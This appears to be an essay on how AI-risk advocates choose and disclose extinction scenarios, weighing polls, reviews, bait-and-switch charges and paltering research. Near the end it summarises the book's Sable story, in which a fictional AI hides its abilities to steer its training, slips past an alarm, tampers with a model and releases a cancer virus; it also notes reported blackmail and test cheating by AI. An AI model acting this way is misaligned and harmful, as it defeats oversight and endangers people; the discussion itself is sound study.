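A pilot study described in *Effective AI Outreach* has a similar limit, since its results are readers' own accounts of how their views changed. After a three-minute article about superintelligence, 52 per cent said they were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophe, and 56 per cent said they were more supportive of regulation. The article used Ajeya Cotra's comparison with a child who inherits a company and has to hire adults to run it, a story about trust that doesn't involve a weapon.

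### Why polls can't settle it

Trippenbach and colleagues report that around 60 per cent of people in various polls up to 2025 were concerned about losing control of AI. But in their own group's survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. People can say they are worried about AI when polled but rarely think about it otherwise.

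Several pollsters have asked people about a 2023 statement by the Center for AI Safety, which says that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside preventing pandemics and nuclear war. Kestin and Soares cite a 2023 poll in which 70 per cent of American voters agreed with it and a 2024 survey in which about 40 per cent of Harvard undergraduates did. The statement mentions pandemics only as a comparison, so people who agree with it may be picturing a virus, a war, a film about robots or nothing in particular.

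Concern about AI doesn't show which kill mechanism people find credible. If 60 per cent of a population fear losing control of AI, 55 per cent might find a pandemic believable and 5 per cent nanotechnology, or hardly anyone might have thought about either. A rise in concern wouldn't distinguish between these cases. Pollsters would have to ask about particular mechanisms, and preferably about how likely each is to work as well as whether it sounds frightening.

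People's reasons for not worrying are more useful. When researchers asked people who disagreed with the statement why, the most common reply, from 36 per cent, was that other problems mattered more, and climate change came up especially often. Warning these people about a more believable weapon might not persuade them much, because they may accept that AI could be dangerous and still think other problems matter more.

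### What advocates report from conversations

Much of the confidence in familiar examples comes from small numbers of conversations. The commenter who proposed a pandemic with a controlled medicine had tried it on fewer than ten people. Even if nine randomly chosen members of the public had all accepted the story, the share of the public who would reject it could still be as high as 28 per cent, because a sample of nine would then include no one who rejects it about one time in twenty (0.72 to the ninth power is roughly 0.05). Friends and acquaintances aren't a random sample, and nobody told the same people a nanotechnology story for comparison.

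There are more reports of nanotechnology putting people off. One forum commenter had seen several social media posts that gave Yudkowsky's "crazy leaps of faith about nanotech" as a main reason for rejecting the whole argument about AI risk. Torres's attack on "diamondoid bacteria" is another example. In *All AGI safety questions welcome*, a forum thread for beginners' questions, someone called nanobots a terrible method of destroying the world because nobody has invented them yet. That objection overlooks the central premise that the AI would invent them, so whoever was giving the warning may have needed to explain superintelligence better before switching to a different example.

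These reports show that the nanotechnology example makes the warning less credible to some readers, but they can't show how large the effect is. People who publicly reject an argument usually say why, while readers who were convinced or indifferent rarely leave a record. Some of the critics might also have rejected the warning whatever example it used, and quoted the nanotechnology example because it sounded the silliest.

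Some people also doubt warnings about bioweapons. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps arguments about AI risk, includes a speaker who thinks that language models add nothing useful to ordinary sources of information about these weapons, and that making them takes practical expertise AI can't supply. Another forum writer, looking for a story their mother would believe, ruled out bioweapons because anyone who uses them to introduce AI then has to explain "two things she doesn't understand". A commenter replied that British civil servants had taken the same threat seriously in 2023. The writer and the commenter could easily both be right about the people they had talked to.

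The campaign group ControlAI recommends starting from whatever the listener already cares about. Its *Talking to friends and the public* suggests opening with a comparison to climate change, as another case of people developing powerful technology before they understood its effects. This is sensible advice for starting a conversation, and it lets the speaker wait until the listener asks before choosing an example of how AI could kill people.

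### Soares's dinner and the endorsements

Soares thinks advocates underestimate how well people respond to the plain truth. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, published before the book came out in 2025, he describes a dinner with an elected official where he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest concern any of them raised was that future AIs might help Iranians produce nuclear material. The official answered, "My worries are much bigger than that", and talked about superintelligence wiping humanity out, possibly starting within three years.

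The guests had offered a less frightening danger to an official who already feared the greater one. The story is a good warning against guessing what an audience can handle, since the guests could have asked what the official thought. But the guests and the official were discussing different dangers, and in Soares's account the official names no kill mechanism, so the dinner doesn't show whether the official would have accepted nanotechnology as an example.

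Soares has also been told that politicians like this one may only be saying what they think their supporters want to hear. He says he can't share all the details of such dinners, and he describes them as anecdotes he has been collecting. Someone looking for cases where frankness worked will tend to remember the ones where it did.

Soares's other evidence is the advance praise for the book. He thinks he and Yudkowsky approached only seven national security professionals. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement, and one said they didn't have time, which Soares admits may have been a polite refusal. He had expected a much worse response. People with some distant personal connection to the two, such as the economist Ben Bernanke and the geneticist George Church, also responded well.

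Soares is open about how he and others filtered the evidence. Cold emails to celebrities got few replies. Most people who work in AI declined to comment, and so did most elected officials, including some who praised the book privately. MIRI's account therefore gives advocates a strong result from a very small group, but little comment from two of the groups they most need to persuade. Endorsers also had time to read a whole book, which is very different from hearing one example over dinner.

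Even without the filters, the praise could have several causes. Readers may have responded to the frankness, or they may already have found the danger from superintelligence believable. In the second case, the endorsements show which beliefs readers welcome, and a frank speaker with an unpopular belief would learn nothing from them. Someone who plainly says "I expect nanotechnology" is as frank as someone who plainly says "I expect superintelligence to kill us", but may be received much less warmly.

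AI also became far more capable between 2023 and 2025, and a listener who watched it improve may accept a warning she would have dismissed two years earlier, however the speaker phrases it. A friend of Soares who helped draft SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, was impressed by the endorsements but pointed out that courage working in 2025 doesn't mean it would have worked in 2023. MIRI includes this caveat in a footnote.

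Soares also claims that listeners take a belief more seriously when the speaker doesn't seem ashamed of it. If he is right, an advocate who dislikes the nanotechnology example will present it badly and then blame the example when it fails. The speaker's manner could easily matter more than whether the example is a virus or a tiny machine. One reader, in the comments on *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, noticed that Soares's model sentences mostly begin with "I", as in "I don't think humanity should be doing it", while the ones he criticises press the listener to agree. Another commenter warned against treating a claim as obvious when the audience doesn't find it so.

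### How reviewers took the story of Sable

The reviews of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* are the closest thing to a public test of how audiences respond to one detailed scenario. Sable, the AI in that scenario, attacks people with a virus, so a reader who dislikes nanotechnology examples might expect the story to be better received.

Swapping tiny machines for a virus evidently doesn't stop reviewers from calling the book's scenario science fiction. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* calls the middle of the book a "near-future sci-fi scenario" and finds the overall argument urgent but "not well developed". The Argument calls the same part a "sci-fi parable", which may only be a description. The label may persist because a computer program that plots to kill everyone is already the most science-fictional part of the story.

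Jakub Kraus (2025) makes the most specific criticism in his Lawfare review, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. Kraus finds Sable's adventures engaging but objects to how passive everyone else is. Sable's makers do no real safety testing, intelligence agencies blame its cyberattacks on human hackers, and a terrible plague goes on for years without anyone suspecting an AI. Kraus thinks these assumptions are already unrealistic and would be much less plausible in a world with AI as advanced as Sable.

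This complaint has little to do with the weapon. A critic could say the same about a story with nanotechnology, except that if everyone dies in the same second, nobody has time to respond in a way that looks foolish. If the mechanism is slower and more familiar, the author has to explain what people were doing in the meantime. That gives sceptical readers more to check, including some claims about institutions they know well.

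Other readers liked the book better. One forum reviewer who wasn't persuaded by its thesis still thought its first two parts, which include the Sable story, were the best available explanation of the basic case for a general audience. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, another semi-outsider review* credits the book with mostly providing the simple, clear version of Yudkowsky's argument that the reviewer had been missing. Both reviewers were judging more than the Sable story, so their reviews don't show that the story itself was persuasive.

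According to Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, the prominent bloggers Scott Alexander and Zvi Mowshowitz recommended the book it reviews to general readers, although they were much less certain of its main premise. The reviewer thinks this is a mistake because "Details matter". Readers who already accept that AI is dangerous can overlook a weak detail, but the people the book is meant to convince have no particular reason to.

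An old example can also hurt a speaker who has moved on to a new one. The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) says Yudkowsky once claimed that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010", though his 1999 guess was about when the technology would arrive. The review judged him partly by that old statement, even though he had since written a story around a virus. It fairly adds that a serial doom-monger can still be right.

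### An experiment that would settle it

Researchers could test the choice of example directly. They would need a real advocate who thinks nanotechnology is the most likely mechanism but believes a pandemic or hacked robots could also work. They would randomly assign people to eight groups. Six would get a story about nanotechnology, a pandemic or robots, each with or without a sentence in which the advocate says what she really expects and why she chose this example. The seventh would get the same warning with no mechanism, and the eighth would read something unrelated.

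The stories should match in length, tone and confidence, and each should explain how the AI keeps running after people die. Otherwise the researchers might be comparing a complete argument with an incomplete one. They should write several versions of each story, so that a clumsy sentence in one version doesn't make the mechanism itself seem implausible.

After reading, people would estimate the chance that misaligned AI kills everyone and the chance that it uses the mechanism in the story they read. They would also say which policies they support, what they think the advocate expects, and how much they trust her. The researchers would then show everyone an interview in which she explains her full view, and ask the same questions again. People who had read the pandemic story without the extra sentence would first learn from the interview that she expects something else.

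The cost of leaving the sentence out is the change in trust among those people, minus the change among people who read the same story with the sentence in it:

cost = (trust after − trust before, *without* the sentence) − (trust after − trust before, *with* it)

Suppose that trust out of ten falls from 6.0 to 4.5 without the sentence and from 5.6 to 5.5 with it. The difference between these changes is −1.5 − (−0.1) = −1.4. The advocate who left the sentence out was slightly more trusted at first but a full point less trusted in the end. The same subtraction for belief in the danger would show whether people also come to doubt the danger when they lose trust in the advocate. If neither trust nor belief fell, advocates could stop worrying that a tailored example will backfire when people find out it was tailored, though the example might still be misleading.

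The experiment would have to be large. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups, researchers need roughly 16/*d*² people in each. The difference between two mechanisms might be only 0.1 standard deviations, since whole news items about catastrophe had modest effects. Detecting it would take 1,600 people per group, or 12,800 in all, somewhat more than Hoes and Gilardi recruited for their three experiments together. A smaller version could drop the robots and the group with no mechanism, leaving five groups and 8,000 people.

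The researchers should also recruit some chemists, virologists and security experts, and let them look things up before they answer. The physicist complained that the phrase "diamondoid bacteria" puts off the people who check it, and an average over the general public could hide that effect. The researchers should question everyone again a month later, when many will have forgotten the details of the story but may still remember whether they felt tricked.

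## When a charge of bait-and-switch is fair

Listeners who find out that an advocate tailored her example may accuse her of *bait-and-switch*, which means winning agreement with one claim and then treating it as agreement with another. Suppose she persuades a legislator that terrorists could use AI to make a disease, and he votes for a rule requiring AI companies to test their models for this. A year later she asks him to support a worldwide halt to AI development, arguing that he has already accepted that AI could kill millions of people. He was thinking of terrorists when he accepted that. A halt needs a further argument about AI that nobody controls, and she hasn't given him one.

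The charge is fair here because she is treating his agreement as support for a claim he never considered. It would be unfair if she came back, told him that the testing rule doesn't address a bigger danger, and argued for that from scratch. People often accept large claims in stages, and it isn't dishonest to make a second argument. He might still resent having believed for a year that terrorists were her main worry.

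Critics of AI safety also make the accusation when nobody has agreed to anything. A critic explains why nanotechnology wouldn't work, and the advocate moves on to a disease. The critic explains how to stop the disease, and she moves on to hacked robots. She is still just as sure that everyone will die, so he suspects that her belief never depended on her examples.

### Soares's case against leading with bioterrorism

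Nate Soares thinks advocates shouldn't use lesser problems as bait. In *Isn’t it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, an online note to his 2025 book with Yudkowsky, he replies to people who think that anyone worried about superintelligence should talk instead about lost jobs, terrorists using ChatGPT, or the water that data centres consume. He doubts there is time to lead officials through gradually scarier problems, because the heads of AI companies were saying in 2025 that AI might outperform human AI researchers within one to four years. The lesser problems also have different solutions, so an official could deal thoroughly with bioterrorism without affecting the race to superintelligence.

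His most interesting objection is that the substitute arguments will sound slightly off. A speaker who considers bioterrorism a secondary problem still has her reasons for thinking so when she argues that it is urgent. The listener will decide that she is either confused or hiding something, and in either case not a promising ally.

In the comments on MIRI's post about courage, Soares listed more drawbacks of talking about lesser dangers. It draws attention away from the main one and confuses people trying to make sense of the situation. It can also turn possible allies into opponents, since a senator who would take extinction seriously may hate the idea of regulating ordinary software and have heard about nothing else. And an advocate who talks only about bioterrorism this year will have less credibility next year when she says everyone is on track to die.

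Soares's evidence for this is weaker than his reasoning. He says the approach has backfired on various occasions, and that years of watching friends "shop around" the bioterrorism problem have produced nothing that would prevent superintelligence. But no other approach has prevented it either, including his own. He concedes that the issues overlap to some extent and that pointing out the overlap can win support. He and Yudkowsky also don't claim to be experts in politics.

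His objections also apply mostly to changing the danger. They apply less to an advocate who changes only the mechanism, say from nanotechnology to a disease. She can still sound fishy if she doesn't believe the disease scenario, and she can still lose credibility later. Both risks depend on what she let her listener think she expected.

One of the commenters who disagreed with Soares took him to be saying that people should always describe an issue exactly as they see it, whoever is listening. The commenter called the strong version of this claim obviously false, though perhaps good advice for someone with Soares's personality. Soares does leave some room for fitting the message to the listener. In a footnote, he suggests telling a senator that he doesn't have to agree, stating one's own view, and offering to work together where their interests overlap. An advocate could then spend a year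 working with that senator on bioterrorism without deceiving him.

Soares also mentions the objection that plenty of people in Washington really care about AI-enabled bioterrorism. Someone whose main concern is bioterrorism isn't baiting anyone by leading with it. Soares bets that many of these people chose the issue because they expected it to be well received, and would put it second if everyone already thought the race to superintelligence was suicidal. He may be right about some of them, but an outsider can't tell which.

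Pressure to be bold can also make people insincere. Another commenter, speaking for people who put the chance of doom at around 25 per cent, said they couldn't honestly tell the public that AI development "is ridiculous and should stop". They could imagine many ways a movement to stop AI would make things worse, much as some of the Iranians who demanded an end to the Shah's regime got a result they hadn't wanted. People with this view would be tailoring their message if they used Soares's blunt sentence.

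### Why the veto of SB 1047 doesn't settle it

Soares and a friend who helped draft SB 1047, the California AI safety bill, drew opposite lessons from its failure. In Soares's summary, the bill more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised the drafters to be much more explicit about the threat of extinction and to ask for rules strong enough to avert it. The first drafts were mild, the legislature weakened them further before passing the bill, and the governor vetoed it.

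The friend concluded that the bill had been slightly too controversial and might have survived if it had been watered down a little more. Soares thought its mildness had hidden the danger. He pointed to Senator Ted Cruz, who said that regulation would put America behind China, and to J.D. Vance, who said that regulation would protect big technology companies from new competitors. Neither man was talking about extinction, which Soares found understandable, because people who believed that everyone was about to die would be unlikely to respond by asking for annual reports.

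The veto can favour one of these theories only if that theory made a veto more likely than the other did:

odds after the veto = odds before × P(veto, if the friend is right) ÷ P(veto, if Soares is right)

Both theories predict trouble for this bill, which was slightly too strong on the friend's view and too weak to make sense on Soares's. If a veto was 60 per cent likely under each theory, it is no reason to favour one over the other. Soares says much the same about the evidence. He and the friend disagree about how a milder bill or a blunter one would have fared, but nobody voted on either.

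They may not have wanted the same thing from the bill, either. Soares recalls telling the drafters that an explicit version would be less likely to pass but would do more for the public debate, though he warns that hindsight may have skewed his memory in his favor. If he did say that, a veto could not have counted against him. A commenter asked which opponents would have supported a stronger bill, since the AI companies and investors who lobbied against it surely wouldn't have. Soares answered that he had wanted a different bill, built around extinction, not the same bill with more restrictions. The commenter also thought SB 1047 would have reduced the risk of an AI takeover, while Soares thought its effect on the debate was somewhere between neutral and quite bad, because it implied that annual reports could more or less handle the problem.

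The remarks by Cruz and Vance favour Soares a little, since they suggest that the warning about extinction hadn't reached either man. But opponents of regulation often talk about China and competition, and might have done so whatever the bill said. Later evidence was just as ambiguous. Cruz asked Elon Musk on a podcast how likely killer robots were to annihilate humanity, and Soares took note of the question, while some of his friends noticed how dismissive Cruz was. Better evidence would come from several states considering bills with the same rules but different stated reasons, especially if someone asked the legislators beforehand what danger they thought each bill addressed.

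None of this makes the drafters guilty of bait-and-switch. Someone who fears extinction can honestly propose a modest reporting rule if she thinks it would help. The charge would be fair if she later counted every vote for the rule as agreement that AI will probably kill everyone.

### When the reasons change and the conclusion doesn't

People inside the field worried about shifting reasons well before the latest critics did. In *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, Adamczewski (2019) compared newer arguments with those in *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom's case relied on a sudden jump in the abilities of one AI system. The jump explained how a single system could overpower everybody else and why people wouldn't learn from smaller failures first. Paul Christiano and Katja Grace later dropped the jump but still feared that misaligned AIs would gradually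 push human values aside. Others worried about dangers that don't require a misaligned AI, namely that people would misuse AI, that it would make war between great powers more likely, or that competition would erode human values.

Adamczewski found that people had generally worked out the newer arguments in less detail, and that it was often unclear which argument motivated a given person. He asked people to say which one motivated them. Otherwise, outsiders can't tell whether they have refuted someone's actual reason or only a reason that someone once mentioned.

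In his 2018 talk *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, Garfinkel called the underlying worry *justification drift*. He said that if a community stays just as interested in AI while its reasons keep changing, that should work like a "check engine light", because it may be a sign of motivated reasoning. Drift is a reason to examine the community's thinking, but it doesn't prove that anything is wrong with it.

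Some of what one finds there is harmless. A reader of Adamczewski's essay pointed out that people who mainly feared the misuse of AI surely existed in 2010, and that the community had grown to include them. In Garfinkel's *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, an online question session, someone who had joined the discussion in 2016 remembered most of today's views as already present then, and thought the mix had changed more because newcomers arrived than because individuals changed their minds. Garfinkel wasn't fully satisfied with this explanation. Many of the arguments that had made people expect gradual progress could have been made ten years earlier, and some were, so he suspected the community had made some mistake in weighing them.

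If newcomers account for most of the change, the charge of bait-and-switch doesn't apply to anyone. People in a community disagree, and if one talks about a sudden jump and another later talks about war, that doesn't make either of them dishonest. A critic needs to identify a particular person or organisation that gave one reason, could no longer defend it, and carried on without acknowledging that.

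Garfinkel, for example, didn't do that. He became interested in the subject through *Superintelligence* and later came to doubt its central argument. As he told Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020), in *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, finding a hole in a published proof doesn't show that the theorem is false, but it does mean that nobody has proved it yet. As his reasons changed, his own estimate of the chance of an existential accident with AI fell roughly tenfold. He became more worried about other ways that AI could damage the long-term future, but not by enough to make up the difference. He kept working on AI and still put the chance of an AI catastrophe over the next century at somewhere between 0.1 and 1 per cent.

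Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of never changing their estimate of the risk. The three run Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world, so they have a stake in the argument. They say Yudkowsky and Soares foresaw neither today's language models nor how easily companies would make them behave in a friendly way, and then said that both fit what they had always believed. They write that such a theory "only ever explains data after the fact".

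This dispute is mostly about what AIs will want, not how an AI would kill people, but the same test applies to both. Yudkowsky and Soares cite AI misbehaviour, such as blackmail in tests and cheating on coding tasks, as what their theory of alien motives predicts. They treat ordinary friendliness as very weak evidence because companies trained the models to be friendly. Barnett and colleagues object that one could explain away anyone's good behaviour this way, including that of a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office.

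Probability theory allows some of this lopsidedness. Suppose someone gives the theory of alien motives a 50 per cent chance, and would raise that to 60 per cent if they saw an AI misbehave. Good behaviour must lower the figure, because the possible new estimates, weighted by how likely each one is, must average 50. If the chance of misbehaviour was 50 per cent, good behaviour should lower the estimate to 40 per cent. If the chance was only 10 per cent, good behaviour should lower it only to about 49.

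Yudkowsky and Soares can therefore treat misbehaviour as strong evidence and friendliness as weak evidence, provided they expected friendliness all along. Barnett and colleagues say that the two never make clear predictions in advance. That is the right complaint, because an expectation announced afterwards counts for very little.

One forum writer answered the general charge well with an analogy. People who warn that a fire will kill a dog can make testable predictions against someone who says the fire will die down. They can't easily do so against someone who agrees that the fire will grow but thinks the dog will be fine, and that person has no early test to offer either. Likewise, a critic who expects AI to become enormously powerful and stay safe may make the same predictions as Yudkowsky about the next few years. The answer is weaker against Barnett and colleagues, who expect companies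 to notice and fix problems along the way, because people can check that as AI improves.

### When "there are other routes" is a good reply

An advocate whose example is rebutted can often reply that she has others. Whether this is fair depends on what the example was for. If a critic claims that people could stop any attack, one attack they wouldn't detect is enough to refute him, so she may offer another if he finds a defence against the first. Similarly, a burglar-alarm salesman can fairly mention the windows after a customer fits a better front door. Still, each good defence should slightly raise her estimate of the defenders' ability.

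If the example was part of an advocate's reason for thinking disaster likely, she should lower her estimate when she gives it up. With the invented routes earlier in the report, ruling out nanotechnology cut the total from 0.60 to 0.42. An advocate who says, "I was at 60 per cent and now I'm at about 40" has answered the charge, even though she still thinks the danger is enormous. Her answer is stronger if she named the other routes, and roughly how much weight she gave each, before anyone attacked the first.

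She may also say that her estimate hasn't moved because it never depended on the example. Yudkowsky can say this about nanotechnology, which he doesn't think his argument needs. This reply is legitimate, but in giving it she concedes that the example was an illustration, so she should tell the critic which premise her estimate does depend on and let him attack that instead.

The routes also have to be separate, which they often aren't. In *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety*, Ngo (2019) lists several distinct arguments but says that most of them "originate from or build on" the one that Yudkowsky and Bostrom made when they founded the field. Other thinkers dispute parts of that argument. Christiano and the economist Robin Hanson, for example, doubt that AI will improve quickly and discontinuously. If they are right, every argument that assumes such a jump fails along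 with the original.

The most independent arguments in Adamczewski's survey are about misuse and war, because they need neither a sudden jump nor a misaligned AI. For the same reason, they don't support the claim that a misaligned AI will kill everyone, and Adamczewski thought the dangers they describe rarely threatened human existence. An advocate who falls back on them still has good reason to worry about AI, but she commits a bait-and-switch in the original sense if she pretends they justify the same conclusion.

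### What happens when people find out

Listeners may punish a misleading speaker whether or not the accusation is strictly fair. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) reports the closest experiments. It distinguishes *paltering*, the active use of true statements to give a false impression, from merely leaving something out. An advocate who never mentions nanotechnology is only omitting something, but one who answers "How would it kill us?" by describing a pandemic she doesn't expect is much closer to paltering.

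Across two pilot studies and six experiments, Rogers and colleagues found that paltering is common in negotiations. According to Time, the research had more than 1,750 participants, and over half of a group of business executives admitted to paltering. An earlier version of the paper reports that palterers can claim more of the value at stake, but they also make it more likely that the talks will collapse and that their reputations will suffer. Observers often judge palterers less harshly than liars. Palterers also judge themselves less harshly, which tempts them to do it again.

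Negotiators expect the other side to be self-interested, but most people who attend a talk about human extinction don't expect that of the speaker. They might therefore feel more betrayed when they learn the truth, or they might forgive a speaker who was trying to save their lives. We can't tell which from these experiments. One of the paper's five authors, Francesca Gino, later faced accusations of fabricating data in other research, which she has denied. Many Co-Authors' *Living #49* is part of an effort to record where the data in her joint papers came from. The accusations aren't a finding against this paper, but they are a reason to repeat the experiments.

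A speaker can also palter by accident. According to *When intents to educate can misinform*, this happens when someone doesn't mean to deceive and doesn't realise that their words are misleading. An expert who says "It could use a pandemic" may not realise that her audience has heard a forecast. Her critics would then be right about what the audience believed but wrong about her motives, and she could correct the misunderstanding as soon as somebody told her.

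### Wolfowitz and the reason everyone could agree on

Choosing a reason for its wide acceptance can later look insincere, as a case from outside AI shows. In May 2003, while American forces were still searching Iraq for weapons of mass destruction, Vanity Fair quoted the deputy defence secretary, Paul Wolfowitz, on why the government had emphasised those weapons in its case for war. In the magazine's version, officials had settled on them "for bureaucratic reasons", because everyone could agree on that one reason. Many people took this as a confession that the weapons had been a pretext.

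*A strange interview last year* (Guibert, 2004), a mailing-list post, reproduces the full transcript, which gives a different impression. The interviewer had asked whether the American troops in Saudi Arabia, whom Osama bin Laden resented, were part of what connected Iraq with the September 11 attacks. Wolfowitz said this happened to be correct, then added that, for reasons that had a lot to do with the government bureaucracy, officials had "settled on the one issue that everyone could agree on" as the core reason. He said "but" and was then interrupted.

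When he resumed, he listed three fundamental concerns: the weapons, Iraq's support for terrorism, and its criminal treatment of its own people. He added a fourth, the connection between the weapons and terrorism, which he called overriding. He said the treatment of Iraqis wasn't enough by itself to justify risking American lives on such a scale, and that officials disagreed most about the links to terrorism.

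A Pentagon spokesman told CNN (2003) that the magazine had misrepresented Wolfowitz by using only part of the quotation. In the Department of Defense's *Deputy Secretary Wolfowitz Interview with Karen DeYoung, Washington Post* (2003), Wolfowitz said that the intelligence agencies had argued about terrorism, but that he could hardly recall a judgement as unanimous as the one about Iraq's chemical and biological weapons. The officials had therefore picked a reason that they believed and that nobody in the government was disputing. His defenders were right that the officials had not invented a pretext.

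The transcripts don't clear him completely. He told the Post that the connection between weapons and terrorism had "in a way" always been the main thing. If so, the reason everyone could agree on was only the uncontroversial half of his own main reason. His best defence is that the government hadn't hidden the rest. He pointed out that Colin Powell, the secretary of state, had presented all three concerns to the United Nations before the war. A speaker who publicly gives her other reasons beforehand is in a much stronger position than one who first mentions them after her main reason has failed.

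Even so, putting the other reasons on record didn't protect the government much. When investigators found no stockpiles, most of the case for war collapsed at once, because the public had heard far more about the weapons than about anything else. The other reasons then sounded like replacements, even though the government had given them before the invasion. The weapons had been a convenient reason because officials agreed about them, but that agreement didn't prove the weapons existed, since the agencies could all be wrong together.

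An advocate who talks only about pandemics, because every audience accepts that example, is open to a similar charge. If engineered diseases become much less frightening, she will have trouble convincing anyone that she always had other reasons to worry about AI.

### When tailoring stops paying

An advocate could accept all this and still think that tailoring wins more support than it loses. Whether it does depends on how likely her audience is to find out. Take some invented numbers. Of every 100 people who hear her, the example she believes in persuades 20, and a tailored example persuades 35. If the audience discovers that she didn't expect what she described, she loses 27.5 supporters on average. With *p* as the chance of discovery, she can expect this many supporters from tailoring:

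35 − 27.5*p*

She keeps all 35 if there is no chance of discovery and 7.5 if discovery is certain. The two examples do equally well when 35 − 27.5*p* = 20, so *p* is 15 ÷ 27.5, or about 55 per cent. If discovery is more likely than that, she would have done better with the example she believes in.

The chance of discovery builds up, so 55 per cent is easier to reach than it may sound. If each new interview or article gives her audience a 10 per cent chance of finding out, the total passes 55 per cent at the eighth. Someone like Yudkowsky, who has been publishing his views on nanotechnology since the 1990s, starts with a much higher chance than an unknown speaker because anybody can look them up.

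The calculation also leaves out the harm to other advocates. Listeners who feel tricked by one person who warned them about AI may stop trusting the next, who did nothing wrong. If each discovery also loses other advocates ten supporters, the threshold falls to 15 ÷ 37.5, or 40 per cent. The speaker who tailors her examples won't notice this loss, because it falls on her colleagues while she gains the extra 15 supporters.

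The calculation also leaves out whether the supporters back the policy she wants. Suppose that everyone she persuades with the sincere example backs it, but only 60 per cent of those she persuades with a pandemic do, because the rest just want better vaccines. Tailoring then brings her 21 useful supporters instead of 35, only one more than the sincere example. She would lose 16.5 of them if the tailoring were discovered, so tailoring does worse on average than the sincere example once the chance of discovery passes 1 ÷ 16.5, or about 6 per cent.

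She could also use the pandemic example and say that it isn't what she expects. The admission might put some people off, so that she persuades 30 instead of 35, but it leaves her audience with nothing to discover. On the original numbers, she would persuade more people on average this way than by keeping quiet if the chance of discovery is above 5 ÷ 27.5, or about 18 per cent.

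## Writing a scenario and saying what kind it is

An advocate who gives one example in conversation can add that it isn't her forecast. Someone who writes a whole scenario makes hundreds of choices, some because they seem likely and others because they are easy to follow or believe. Readers wouldn't put up with a disclaimer on each, so the writer needs another way to tell them which parts are forecasts. Yudkowsky and Soares had this problem when they invented Sable, as did Kokotajlo and his colleagues when they wrote *AI 2027*.

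### The story of Sable

The company Galvanic finishes training Sable, an AI with a long-term memory that does most of its thinking in strings of numbers and thinks better the more computers it runs on. Galvanic gives it a large set of maths problems and runs it on 200,000 chips for sixteen hours. In that time it has about as many thoughts as a person could have in fourteen thousand years. Galvanic has trained its AIs not to escape, but Sable's thinking drifts into something like a new language, and an alarm that should go off doesn't. Sable could prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, but that would attract attention, so it solves a few other problems in a way that steers its own further training. Copies of Sable break into Galvanic and tamper with a smaller model the company is making from it. Sable builds a specialist in biomedicine and makes a virus that gives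 people cancer. Its first targets, according to The Spectator, are AI researchers. The survivors depend on treatments that AI designs, and they hand over more and more computing power. Eventually Sable's technology approaches the limits of physics and humanity is gone. Sable boils the oceans to cool its machines and moves on to the stars.

Yudkowsky and Soares explain these choices in the online notes to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, and their reasons differ from one part of the story to the next. They chose the opening because it was plausible and easy to write, and they briefly sketch three alternatives. In the first, a breakthrough in memory or learning produces a new kind of AI. In the second, progress stalls for years and people decide that the boom was hype, until somebody finds a better algorithm. In the third, AI spreads gradually through the economy without a breakthrough,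 people patch its faults, and on an ordinary day the world passes the point where AIs acting together could push humans aside.

To show why an accurate story would be hard to read, they imagine describing social media, globalisation and obesity to people in 1925, most of whom had never listened to a radio or driven a car. The story would be mostly explanation, and much of it would sound absurd, so they call their own version "more plausible, and thus less realistic".

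The middle of the story is more clearly tailored. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that they wanted an "especially slow and comprehensible scenario" that they still found plausible. They could have had Galvanic tell Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and skipped from the start of the story almost to the end. They think that could really happen but would have been less believable in a story. They cite a headline about the company xAI, which won a Department of Defense contract while its chatbot Grok was still identifying as Adolf Hitler, and suspect that nobody would have accepted the same event in a story about Galvanic.

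Slowing Sable down is an unusual kind of tailoring because it makes things harder for the AI. A reader who accepts that a slow Sable would defeat humanity should accept that a fast one would too. Similarly, Yudkowsky and Soares write in the notes' list of questions that they made Galvanic fairly careful "to provide a challenge to Sable". But a slower story also gives the people in it more time to act, and some reviewers objected to how little they do.

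*Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?* describes the ending differently, as an "actual best guess according to what's physically possible". Molecular nanotechnology returns here as artificial protein factories and "tiny molecular machines", along with star-sized computers and a method of mining the sun for fuel. By this stage Sable has already beaten humanity without any general ability to build things atom by atom, so a reader who thinks nanotechnology is nonsense can reject much of the last chapter without changing the outcome for humanity.

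But "best guess" is easy to over-read. Yudkowsky and Soares are guessing how good technology can get, and they say that the exact technologies are hard to call. They aren't predicting which of them would kill people. Readers can't learn from the story how the two expect to die, because the cancer virus is in the part they slowed down for the reader's benefit and the tiny machines are part of a guess about physics.

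### Does the story fit their call for plain speaking?

Soares tells other advocates to state their real worry without embarrassment. The story mostly meets that standard. He and Yudkowsky changed the mechanism and the pace, but the danger is still extinction by superintelligence, which any reader of the book would recognize as their main worry.

Even so, they made the middle of the scenario slower because a faster version would have felt less plausible, and Soares criticises other people for making that sort of guess about an audience. Publishing their reasons mostly excuses them. A reader who looks up the notes will learn that they expect something stranger than Sable and possibly much faster, so they are not hiding a milder opinion.

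The book gives readers part of this information. Its second part is titled "One Extinction Scenario", according to SuperSummary's study guide, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky and Soares say that they tried to emphasise how many options Sable has, and that the story follows one of them arbitrarily. They add in their introduction to the scenario's notes that a longer book would have explored several. An attentive reader of the printed book should therefore gather that the route is only one of many.

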